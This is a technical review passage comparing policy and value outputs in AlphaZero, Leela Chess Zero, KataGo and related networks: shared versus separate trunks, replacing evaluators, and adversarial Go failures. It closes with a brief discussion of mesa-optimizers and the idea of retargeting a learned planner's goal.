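The chess and small-game results differ partly because the studies used different measures. Sandmann and colleagues compared the value output with the raw policy, while Grupen and colleagues based their divergence measure on the search's choices. Measured against the search's choices, the chess network also looks inconsistent on forgotten puzzles. The search puts 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, but the value head's direct evaluation of the same position rates a loss as more likely than a win. The value output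 therefore agrees with the raw policy but conflicts with the search's choices.

The divergence can also be large even when the search and the values agree completely. Values lie between -1 and 1, so $\pi_v$ never gets very concentrated. With two legal moves, one winning and one losing, perfect values give the winning move only 88% of the probability. A search that always chooses the winning move then has a divergence of 0.13.

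This minimum rises with the number of legal moves. In 1Egyn, the winning capture has a value of about 1 and the other 37 moves are close to -1, so $\pi_v$ gives the capture only 17%. If the search put all its visits on that capture, the divergence would be about 1.8. That is higher than either average in the table, even though the search and the values after each move would agree about as well as they could.

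One of the study's own results fits this criticism. The researchers also trained a version of AlphaZero from random starting positions, so that its training covered all of tic-tac-toe. This version made almost no large value errors, yet its divergence was higher than the ordinary version's. Grupen and colleagues take this to mean that an accurate value function can still be inconsistent with the policy. The search may instead have concentrated its visits on one of several equally good moves, which the measure also counts as misalignment.

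The measure can't explain everything, because the errors against known results don't depend on it. Training probably accounts for some of the rest. The small-game networks had only two or four residual blocks and trained with 25 or 50 simulations per move. Training that quickly settles on good play also includes few of the positions that bad play leads to, and the value errors were concentrated in those positions. But rare positions alone don't produce conflict, because Leela's two outputs agree on average on the forgotten puzzles, which were probably absent from its training too.

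It is harder to say whether the games themselves matter. In small games the correct answer is known, whereas the one-move expansion compares the network only with itself, so it can't detect a mistake that the policy and the value share. Grupen (2023) adds in his dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, that without search the policy network was also far from optimal, and that search hid the weaknesses of both outputs. This is closer to chess, where both outputs miss the win and the search finds it. The most direct way to settle this would be to calculate the expansion for the small-game networks and see whether it matches their direct readings.

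### Shared layers or linked targets

If both outputs were perfectly accurate for the same player, the Bellman equation would hold even if they came from two networks that shared no weights. So agreement in positions that both outputs get right can't show whether they share computation. Agreement in forgotten puzzles is more informative because both outputs miss what the search would find, to a similar degree on average.

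One explanation is that both errors come from the shared trunk. If the late layers fail to pass on the information that a sacrifice works, the policy head gives the move too little probability and the value head estimates too low a value for the position. The other explanation is that the two outputs depend on separate computations that learned similar patterns. Giving up a queen usually loses, and both the visit counts and the game results in Leela's training data would have reflected that.

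Training can also spread errors between the policy and value outputs, even if they share no layers, because each output's training target depends partly on the other output. The search gives most of its visits to moves with high average value-head estimates, which is why low value-head error strongly predicts good play, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). A policy head that imitates the search is therefore also trained on the value head's mistakes.

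The policy and value outputs can also fail together just because the task is hard. *Impartial Games* (2022) trained AlphaZero on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps. Which player should win depends on a parity calculation over the sizes of all the heaps, which is difficult for neural networks to learn. With seven heaps, the policy's top move was hardly better than a random choice, and the value output was barely more accurate than a coin flip at telling won positions from lost ones. We would expect both to fail if neither output can compute the parity, whether or not they share a trunk.

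For chess, there is some causal evidence that the move and value outputs share a cause. In the puzzles that T82 solves, cutting a single attention link in L12H12 lowers both the probability of the correct move and the predicted chance of winning. Nobody has shown the same for the errors in forgotten puzzles. The steering experiments offer a simple test, since reducing the network's caution at layer 13 recovers most of the forgotten solutions. If this raised the direct value reading as well as the probability of the correct move, the two errors would probably have a common source in the trunk. If only the move changed, they would be at least partly separate.

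The other test is to train the two outputs in separate networks, with no shared trunk, on the same games and check whether their mistakes still match. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a pair of networks, but compares them with the shared design by win rate, not by how well the two outputs agree.

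## What happens when evaluation and move choice are trained in separate networks?

AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined them into one network with a shared trunk, and its developers compared this design with separate networks. Later studies made similar comparisons in small-board Go and video games. A shared trunk is optional, and whether it helps seems to depend partly on which output has the noisier training signal.

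### From two networks to one

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, summarises how DeepMind trained AlphaGo. The policy network had 13 layers and first learned to predict experts' moves from 28 million positions, reaching 57% accuracy. After a day of self-play, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, without any search, compared with 11% before self-play. The value network had 14 layers and learned to predict the winner from 30 million self-play positions.

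AlphaGo's search took its move probabilities from the original policy network. DeepMind suggested this was because the original gave weight to a wider range of good moves. Replacing a separate policy network leaves the value network's weights unchanged, whereas in a joined network any change to the shared trunk can affect both outputs. To evaluate a position, AlphaGo's search averaged the value network's output with the result of a quick playout, in which a much cruder policy finished the game.

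The AlphaGo Zero team compared joined and separate networks, building each kind both from plain convolutional layers and from residual blocks. According to *Learning to Play*, joining the networks made move prediction slightly less accurate, reduced the value error, and added 600 Elo points to the program's strength. A player with a 600-point advantage should win about 97% of games:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-600/400}} \approx 0.97$$

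Move prediction got slightly worse, so the gain presumably came from elsewhere. It may have come from the more accurate value output or from speed, because a joined network needs one pass per position instead of two, so a search with a fixed time limit can examine more positions. The Elo figure doesn't separate these effects. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) cites the same figure as an earlier result. It also puts the gain from residual blocks at another 600 points.

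### Why a shared trunk might help

The clearest benefit of sharing one network is that it takes less computation. A separate value network needs its own trunk, while a value head adds very few weights to a shared one. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), says that combining the networks made training and evaluation more efficient. *Deep Pepper* (2018), which describes a small chess program, also reports that one network with two heads was much faster than two networks, with no significant loss in performance. The two heads shared only the first layer, though, so the result is weak evidence about a deep shared trunk.

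Another argument is that the two tasks need much the same information. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economics paper, calls policy and value "dual objects" because each implies the other. Someone who knows the value of every position can choose a move by comparing the positions that follow. Knowing how both players choose moves is also enough to find a position's value, by playing the game to the end.

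But both derivations take many steps, and a network has to produce its two outputs in one pass. These outputs can depend on quite different information, even in the same position. If a player in check has only one legal move, choosing it takes no judgement, but the value may depend on the whole board. If a player is a queen and a rook ahead, the value is obvious, but the player may still have to calculate carefully to avoid stalemate.

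*Learning to Play* attributes part of the 600 points to regularisation: the second task makes the network less likely to memorise its training data. Memorising is a particular danger for the value output because a 200-move game gives 200 closely related examples with the same result, so a network can reduce its error just by recognising the game. To avoid this, AlphaGo's developers trained the value network on positions that weren't closely related. In AlphaGo Zero, the trunk also has to predict the search's choice of move, which changes every turn, so recognising the game helps less. This would explain why joining the networks improved the value but not the move predictions.

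Sharing layers between the policy and value networks doesn't always make a clear difference. In *Neural Machine Translation with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020), translation scores were similar whether the two networks shared an encoder (the layers that process the source sentence) or had separate ones, though more experiments are needed, according to the paper.

### Three designs in 9×9 Go

A more recent comparison appears in an appendix to *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. The study's agent, KLENT, learns board games without tree search. Besides move probabilities, its network predicts action values, the expected result after each possible move, instead of a single position value. During training, KLENT picks moves by combining the two outputs:

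$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) + \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\alpha + \beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy output's probability for move $a$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the predicted result. The constant $\alpha$ keeps the choices varied, and $\beta$ keeps them close to the current policy. The study used $\alpha = 0.03$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If two moves have equal policy probabilities and their predicted results differ by 0.1, the better one gets about 68% and the other 32%. The policy output then learns to match $\pi'$, so it gradually absorbs the action values, much as AlphaZero's policy head absorbs search results.

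The researchers trained three designs on 9×9 Go and kept everything else the same:

| Design | 200 million | 400 million | 600 million | 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared output for both quantities | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Shared trunk with two heads | 53% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Two full networks | 61% | 85% | 87% | 89% |

The columns give the number of uses of the game simulator during training. The percentages are win rates over 1,024 games against a fixed, previously trained opponent. Neither side searches, and KLENT always plays the policy output's top move. The value output therefore affects these results only through training, whereas in AlphaGo Zero it also guides the search during play.

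The design with one shared output fails almost completely. The researchers conclude that a single head is too restrictive, even for two closely related quantities. Part of the reason may be the same limit that flattened the move probabilities Grupen and colleagues derived from position values. If 82 predicted results also determined the move probabilities through an ordinary softmax, a winning move among 81 losing ones would get only about 8%. The two training targets would then conflict no matter how good the trunk was.

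Two full networks learn faster at first, but the shared trunk catches up. The researchers prefer the shared trunk because two networks take about twice the computation time. With the same computing budget, the shared trunk reaches 80% when the two networks are at 61%, and 89% when they are at 85%.

Comparing the designs after equal amounts of experience is a better test of whether the tasks interfere. In that comparison, the separate networks lead by 8 points, then 5, then 2, and then not at all. The early lead could mean that the two tasks interfere in a shared trunk. It could also come from size, because two networks have about twice as many weights and the comparison does not include a shared network that large. The smaller gaps are also uncertain, because chance alone gives a win rate over 1,024 games a standard error of 1 to 2 points, and differences between training runs add to that.

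### Actors and critics outside board games

Researchers in reinforcement learning often call the part that chooses actions the actor and the part that predicts future reward the critic. Much of the evidence on separating them comes from Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels, so researchers can test an agent on levels it hasn't played. The usual training algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted. After training, the actor plays without the critic.

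Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, found that sharing layers was critical for PPO in Procgen, but that training one output could interfere with the other. Sharing also makes it hard to give value training more passes over the same data than policy training, even though value training benefited from repeated passes and policy training hardly did.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) kept two networks but also trained the policy network to predict values after every 32 rounds of policy training, with a penalty for changing its choice of actions. This method learned faster than PPO in nearly every game, though it performed worse if the extra training came too often. A single network did almost as well, as long as value errors changed the shared layers only during the extra training. The benefit of sharing therefore seems to come mainly from training the policy network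 to predict values, which doesn't require permanently shared layers. *DNA* (2022) also uses separate networks, with a distinct training phase that transfers knowledge from the value network to the policy network.

Features learned for value prediction can also harm move choice. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the Procgen game Ninja. Two levels open with essentially the same scene, except that one has a black background and the other a blue one. The correct action in both is to move right, but a trained agent takes 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. Reaching the goal earns 10 points. With a made-up discount of 1% per step, the opening scenes are worth about 7.9 and 6.1 points. The network can't see the rest of the level, but it can learn to predict the difference from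 the background color. If the actor shares those features, it may play badly on new levels with different backgrounds.

Raileanu and Fergus used separate policy and value networks, and also trained the policy network to predict the advantage of an action, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage depends less on the length of the level than the value does, and predicting it still gives the policy network a useful second task.

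Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the actor and critic each encode when they are separate networks. They estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing a network's activations reduces uncertainty about another variable. The table compares separate PPO networks with a shared one in Procgen.

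| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is playing | -20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | -48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | -96% | +324% |

The actor specialises in information about actions, and the critic in how the game unfolds and which level it is. But the separate actor encodes 37% more about future reward than the shared network does, although it has no value target. Garcin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data, because the critic's estimates influence which actions the agent learns to take, and the agent ends up in situations where the screen reveals more about future reward. The actor extracts about the same fraction of the available information as the shared network does. Separating the weights therefore doesn't remove value information from the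 actor. The small Go network that seemed to encode territory after learning only from human moves may be a similar case.

In the same study, separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra size doesn't explain their advantage. This is hard to reconcile with Cobbe and colleagues' result, since both studies used PPO on Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus also describe simply separating the networks as a failure. Different training settings may explain the conflict. The review *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the critic's error dominates training, the shared features may suit value prediction but work poorly for the policy.

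Garcin and colleagues also argue that a shared trunk generally can't be optimal for both tasks. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, while the critic needs the number of parts left. But their definition of "optimal" requires a representation to contain only what its own task needs. A large enough trunk could hold both kinds of information and serve both tasks well without meeting that definition.

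### What changes with self-play and search

PPO's actor learns from a noisy estimate of whether one chosen action was better than expected. Raileanu and Fergus point out that the critic's error gives denser and less noisy feedback, which helps explain why the actor can benefit from value training.

In AlphaZero, the roles are probably reversed. The policy head is trained on probabilities for every move in every position, while the value head is trained on a single result per game. The value head should therefore benefit more from a shared trunk, which fits the AlphaGo Zero comparison. KLENT's policy head also learns from a full set of move probabilities, and sharing a trunk didn't help it learn more from the same amount of experience.

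In chess and Go, the nearest equivalent to the problem with backgrounds in Ninja is memorising the results of training games. The match isn't exact, because in chess and Go the whole board is visible and every game follows the same rules. Poor value outputs also do more damage in AlphaZero than in PPO, because AlphaZero's search uses them to choose every move.

### The test these comparisons leave out

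AlphaGo shows that strong play doesn't require a shared trunk, and the later comparisons give rough estimates of how much separation helps or hurts. These results don't show which components of a jointly trained trunk are used for moves, for the value, or for both. One trunk might use half of its components for moves and the other half for the value, while an equally strong one used every component for both. Comparing the win rate of either trunk with that of a separately trained pair of networks would give the same result.

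Ablating the parts of a single trunk could tell these cases apart. For each component $i$, such as one of T82's attention heads, a researcher would record two averages over many positions:

$$d_p(i) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbf{p} \,\|\, \mathbf{p}^{-i})\right], \qquad d_v(i) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbf{w} \,\|\, \mathbf{w}^{-i})\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ holds the move probabilities, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the win, draw and loss probabilities, and the superscript $-i$ marks the outputs without component $i$. Dividing each figure by its average over all components of the same kind puts the two on a common scale. The adjusted figures, $\tilde d_p$ and $\tilde d_v$, give a selectivity score:

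$$S_i = \frac{\tilde d_v(i) - \tilde d_p(i)}{\tilde d_v(i) + \tilde d_p(i)}$$

A component that affects only the moves scores -1, and one that affects only the value scores 1. A head whose removal has three times the average effect on the value and an average effect on the moves would score 0.5. Two separate networks are a useful reference point because every component that has any effect scores exactly -1 or 1. If most of the influential components in a joint trunk scored near 0, the value and the moves would depend largely on the same components.

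Based on the puzzle experiments on T82, L12H12 might score near 0 and L14H3 closer to 1. Ordinary positions would be a fairer test than puzzles, where both outputs depend on a single winning move. Removing components one at a time can miss a function that several share, since the others may compensate. The researcher should therefore also remove all the high-scoring components together and check on new positions whether only the value output fails.

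## Can the value output be detached, replaced or used alone?

The search receives the policy and value outputs as separate numbers, so a programmer can replace either one without changing the network's weights. Leela's software has several settings that do this. The value output alone is enough to choose good moves. It can also be used to pursue a different goal, but a policy head trained for the old goal slows the switch.

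### Removing one output at a time

According to an appendix to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a trained AlphaZero would play almost at random if a random function replaced its value head, but only somewhat worse than usual if equal probabilities replaced the policy head's output. Replacing PPO's critic after training, by contrast, would not affect play.

The appendix presents this as an "intuitive explanation" and reports no games. The argument is based on the search rule, which gives the policy less influence as visits accumulate.

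The argument for the policy head is strongest when the search is large compared with the number of legal moves. The agents in the study used 300 simulations per move. Connect Four has at most seven legal moves, so equal probabilities would still give each one more than 40 visits. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, which leaves about ten visits each. An empty Go board has 361 points, which is more than the number of simulations. The loss from a uniform policy could therefore be small in one game and severe in another.

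The claim about the value head also depends on what replaces it. If the new function rates every position as 0, all the averages are equal, so the search always visits the move with the highest $P_a/(1+n_a)$, and the visits are roughly proportional to the policy's probabilities. The program then plays the move with the highest policy probability, which in Leela's case is usually a good one. A function that assigns each position a random number would do more damage, because the search would spend visits on moves that happened to score well. But averaging would cancel some of the noise, and the rules would still score any checkmates in the tree correctly. An experiment on removing the value head should therefore try both a constant and random numbers.

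### Choosing moves by value alone

Researchers have measured how well each output plays without the other. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela's T82 network, each in three modes. In the policy mode, the program plays the most probable move. In the value mode, it evaluates the position after every legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The third mode is an ordinary search with 400 simulations.

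| Program and mode | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, search | 2858 | 99.6% |

The value mode is stronger than the policy mode by 215 Elo points in AlphaZero and 126 in Leela, equivalent to scoring about 78% and 67% against it. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports a typical gap of about 150 points on difficult puzzles. For a newer Leela network, Wizwand's *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament 200 games per pair (test)*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists ratings of 2,466 for the value mode and 2,374 for the policy mode.

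The value mode uses about 30 network passes instead of one, and each pass starts from a position where a candidate move has already been played. This one-move search avoids the hardest part of many puzzles, as the forgotten puzzles showed, so the gaps above don't mean that the value head is more accurate than the policy head on a given position.

The extra passes also take time. Leela took 4 milliseconds per move in the policy mode and 117 in the value mode, where the researchers ran the evaluations one after another. The 400-simulation search took 116 milliseconds and was 440 points stronger, so someone who has both outputs would rarely use the value alone for serious play. Using the value alone is still a useful test, and Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.0* release notes list both single-output modes as options.

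Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks that had only one output from the start. They took positions from human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate them for 50 milliseconds each. One kind of network learned to predict the value of a position, another the value of each legal move, and a third, the move imitator, learned to predict Stockfish's best move. The table compares small versions with 9 million parameters. Elo figures in each column are relative to the move imitator.

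| Training target | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Position value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position provides one position value but about 30 move values, so the same games give the network in the first row far more training data. When each network trained on 40 million examples, the two value predictors were about equally strong, and both clearly beat the imitator. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the imitator is weaker because it learns only the best move, not how the other moves compare. AlphaZero's policy head has less of this problem because it trains on each move's share of the search visits.

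The largest network that predicts move values, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans. A network can therefore play strongly without an output that proposes moves, as long as ordinary code lists the legal ones. But these networks weren't trained to propose moves alongside predicting their values, so their success doesn't show that AlphaZero's shared trunk computes value separately from move proposals.

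A network that plays by value alone also tends to have trouble finishing won games. The researchers counted every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so several moves can share the top score. In one game, the network chose a mate in five over a mate in three. It may switch to a different line again on later moves, and it sometimes draws a won game. To work around this, the researchers consulted Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99%. Leela uses its third head for a similar purpose. By default, once a position's value is beyond 0.8 in either direction, the search can add a bonus of up to 0.03 for a quicker win or a slower loss.

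Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network that has no policy output, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can adjust the first layer's result instead of recomputing it, which keeps each evaluation fast. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the network learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the larger networks in Leela and AlphaZero, which also output a policy to guide the search.

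NNUE is still a separate module, and a developer can train a new one without retraining a policy network. But it lacks the named, adjustable weights of the old evaluation function.

### Changing what counts as a good result

Leela's value head outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so users can change the goal after training. The draw-score setting controls how much a draw is worth to White. At 0, scoring is normal. At -1, a draw counts as a loss for White, as in Armageddon tie-breaks, which White must win.

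Suppose White can choose between two positions, with made-up probabilities:

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Normal value | Armageddon value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.20 | -0.40 |
| Sharp | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.00 | -0.10 |

The quiet position is better under normal scoring, but the sharp one is better under Armageddon scoring. Getting the new ranking only requires weighting the same win, draw and loss probabilities differently, which AlphaZero's single value output wouldn't allow.

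Another setting, contempt, adjusts the win, draw and loss probabilities for a difference in strength between the players. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that users can enter the players' ratings, and the program makes the adjustment before the search uses the probabilities. A player facing a weaker opponent can use contempt to look for openings that lead to fewer draws.

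The displayed score may differ from the one that guides the search. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the program by default tries to display an objective evaluation even when contempt has changed the values the search uses. A separate setting displays the internal values instead. Anyone using the score to infer what the program is aiming for needs to know which value is displayed.

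Both settings replace the last step of the evaluation but keep the network's forecast, which comes from games in which both players treated a draw as half a point. If White must win, White will take more risks, which changes the true chances of all three results. The draw score does not account for this. A Leela test run called T71.5 took a more thorough approach and trained the network only on Armageddon games, so that it could learn what happens when White must win and Black needs only a draw.

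An earlier version of the draw score had little effect on Leela's choice of openings, and White's winning chances from the starting position were too slim for good Armageddon play. The unchanged policy head may have contributed, since it still favoured openings that suited normal scoring. The release post for contempt warns that the new feature doesn't affect the policy either, and so recommends searching at least 10,000 nodes. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) gives the same minimum.

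Leela's BT3 and BT4 networks also have more than one policy head on a shared trunk, and Leela's developers used an "optimistic" one for their puzzle comparison. Attaching another head to the same trunk is therefore practical, at least for move choice.

### Why the old policy delays a new preference

A small example shows where the 10,000 nodes go. Suppose a new evaluator dislikes move A, the old policy's favourite, and would like move B if the search ever tried it. Move A has a prior probability of 0.90 and an average value of -0.5. Move B has a prior of 0.01 and no visits. Leela gives an untried move a starting value somewhat below the current position's value, here -0.6. With $c = 1.5$ in the search rule and ten visits spent on other moves, the scores are:

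| Total visits | Visits to A | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | -0.5 + 0.15 = -0.35 | -0.6 + 0.15 = -0.45 |
| 400 | 390 | -0.5 + 0.07 = -0.43 | -0.6 + 0.30 = -0.30 |

A still scores higher than B after 100 visits, but B would score clearly higher by 400. If the other moves stay at ten visits, B's score overtakes A's at a total of 186, and the search doesn't run the new evaluator on the position after B until then.

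Suppose it gives that position a value of 0.5 for the player. B's score rises to about 0.6, and the search sends all its next visits there. But Leela plays the move with the most visits, and A already has 176. B needs 177 to pass it, which brings the total to 363. A search that stops before 186 visits never tries B. If the search stops between about 190 and 360 visits, Leela plays A despite strong evidence that B is better.

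The delay grows quickly as the prior falls. The exploration term for an untried move is $cP\sqrt{N}$, so when the other scores hardly change, a move with a prior ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as many visits before the search tries it. In this example the increase is smaller, because A's exploration term also shrinks as the search continues. With a prior of 0.001, the search first tries B after about 6,100 visits instead of 186. The same delay can occur deeper in the tree, where the old policy also guides which follow-up moves the search tries.

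Search settings can shorten the delay. Leela's default policy temperature of 1.36 evens out the probabilities, reducing A's advantage over B from 90 to 1 to about 27 to 1. The starting value for untried moves matters even more. According to Lc0, AlphaZero sets it to 0, as if those moves led to a draw. B would then score above A in both rows of the table, and the search would have tried it much earlier. How long an old policy delays a new evaluator therefore depends on the search, and a large enough search can overcome that delay unless the policy gives the better move a probability of exactly zero.

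The alternative is to retrain the policy so that it catches up with the values. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, did this with a recent Leela network that plays from a single pass. It played games against itself without search, and the researchers scored each move by how much it improved the value estimate:

$$A(s,m) = \big(1 - v(s_m)\big) - v(s)$$

Here $v$ is the expected number of points, from 0 to 1, for the side to move, so $1 - v(s_m)$ is the player's expected points after the move. If a player expects 0.5 points and a sacrifice leaves the opponent expecting 0.1, the player now expects 0.9 and the sacrifice scores 0.4. Training raises the probability of moves with positive scores. An extra penalty keeps the network from dropping moves that the original policy rated highly.

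After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. In the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the solution second or third. Retraining recovered no solution to which the original policy had given a probability below about 5%. The cause is similar to that of the delay in the search example. The network has to play a move to learn that it is good, and it chooses its training moves from its own policy.

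The study also shows that puzzle scores are a poor substitute for playing strength. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost about 260 Elo points. Anyone who replaces an evaluator or a policy should therefore test the replacement in full games as well as in positions chosen to reveal the change.

### Retraining a head on an unchanged trunk

Even if a policy head is out of date, the trunk may already contain what a better head would need. Maia-2 allows a clean test of this. It is a transformer that predicts human players' moves, including their mistakes, and takes the players' ratings as an input. Changing the rating therefore changes its play without changing any weights.

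Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move at some higher rating. They trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a piece on a given square is under threat or whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. The probes were about 96% accurate on average at every rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest.

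The researchers then froze the trunk and retrained only the policy head, a single linear layer with 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate head for each of 71 concepts, using positions in which the best move responds to that concept. They also tried steering, which amplified internal features associated with the concept without changing any weights. The table shows how often each version found the best move in new positions.

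| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original | Steering | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

A linear head can only reweight its inputs, so the trunk's low-rating activations must already contain most of the information needed to choose these moves. Heads trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so they didn't need weights fitted specifically to the low-rating activations.

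However, the new heads did worse than the original head on positions about concepts other than their own, in all but the lowest band. The 82.8% is an average over 71 heads, each tested on its own kind of position, so it doesn't show that any single head plays well on all positions.

Jiao and colleagues also don't claim to have found where Maia-2 normally turns a low rating into weak play. The rating enters the trunk at each transformer block, and the policy head has no separate rating input. Retraining the policy head can compensate for a low rating, but the original mechanism may lie earlier in the network. Results from Maia-3, a later network with eight layers, make it less likely that the policy head alone is responsible. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* removed Maia-3's attention heads one at a time. As the rating input rose from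 700 to 2500, the average depth of the attention heads that influenced a forking move increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers.

Maia-2 imitates people and plays without search, so its results may not carry over to Leela. The experiment also did not change Maia-2's value head. A matching test on Leela would freeze the trunk and retrain only the value head on Armageddon games. If the new head predicted results about as well as a network trained entirely on such games, the trunk would already contain the information needed to evaluate positions under the new goal. If the new head did much worse, replacing the evaluator would require changing shared layers, which could also affect the policy.

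### Positions unlike the training games

A new goal or a different policy can lead the program into positions that were rare in its training games. Playing by value alone carries a similar risk, because the program compares the positions after all legal moves, including terrible moves that neither player would normally choose. If the value head greatly overrates one of these positions, the program plays the move that leads to it. Leela's results show that the benefits outweigh this risk on average, but they don't show how accurate the value head is in unusual positions.

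As in tic-tac-toe, value estimates tend to be worse for rarer positions, even within self-play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* compared AlphaZero's values in Connect Four with exact solutions. Larger networks made smaller errors. The average error rose as positions became rarer, even though rarer positions usually came later in the game and took a conventional solver less time. Accuracy therefore depended more on how often the network had seen a position than on how hard it was to solve.

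The choice of training positions can have a very large effect. Ruoss and colleagues normally removed duplicate positions from their data so that common openings didn't dominate. When they restored the natural frequencies, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, which they suggest was due to the loss of variety. Their network that predicts move values was trained only on legal moves, so the values it outputs for illegal moves have no meaning. When they let it choose from all 1,968 moves in its vocabulary, its highest-valued move was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions.

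Leela played poorly in some handicap games, in which one side starts with pieces missing. Its developers saw reasonable play even when a rook and a knight were missing, but poor play when they removed bishops, so the amount of missing material isn't a reliable guide to how well the network will play. Their report doesn't separate the policy's errors from the value's.

The best-known failures come from Go, where from 2022 onward researchers trained opponents that reliably beat KataGo, a superhuman program built on AlphaZero's approach. In the most successful strategy, the opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, called a cyclic group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo rates its position as nearly won until it is too late to save the ring. More search reduces the number of losses but doesn't eliminate them. A strong human amateur also learned to win this way.

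The failure affects the choice of moves as well as the value output, since the program keeps playing elsewhere while the ring is in danger. Replacing the policy alone would therefore be unlikely to fix it. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, which helped against the known attacks, but in 2024 researchers still trained new opponents that beat the strengthened versions. Those results don't show how vulnerable the programs of 2025 and 2026 are.

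## What do these networks imply for finding and replacing a planner's goals?

Leela's users can make it play for a different result by changing a setting, and some AI safety researchers hope to do something similar with far more general systems. They would look inside a trained planner for the part that holds its goal, check what the goal is, and replace it if it is wrong. AlphaZero-style engines are only a partial precedent for this, because people specified their "value" output and wrote the search that uses it. The engines are therefore good evidence about what happens when someone replaces an evaluator, but not about whether other systems contain one.

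### The hope of an explicit goal

Much of the discussion starts from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. If a trained network runs such a search, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded.

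In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to head for doors or to head for red things, and either goal would get full reward in training. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Researchers who could read the agent's objective directly could tell which goal it had learned without seeing it in such a maze.

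John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes changing a network's objective as well as reading it, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It rests on the assumptions that the network has an internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions, and that it has developed a general-purpose search that can serve many goals. Researchers would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept.

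This would solve what researchers call the inner alignment problem, the gap between the objective that training rewards and the one the system pursues. Someone would still have to choose the target. Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail, and wouldn't trust the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

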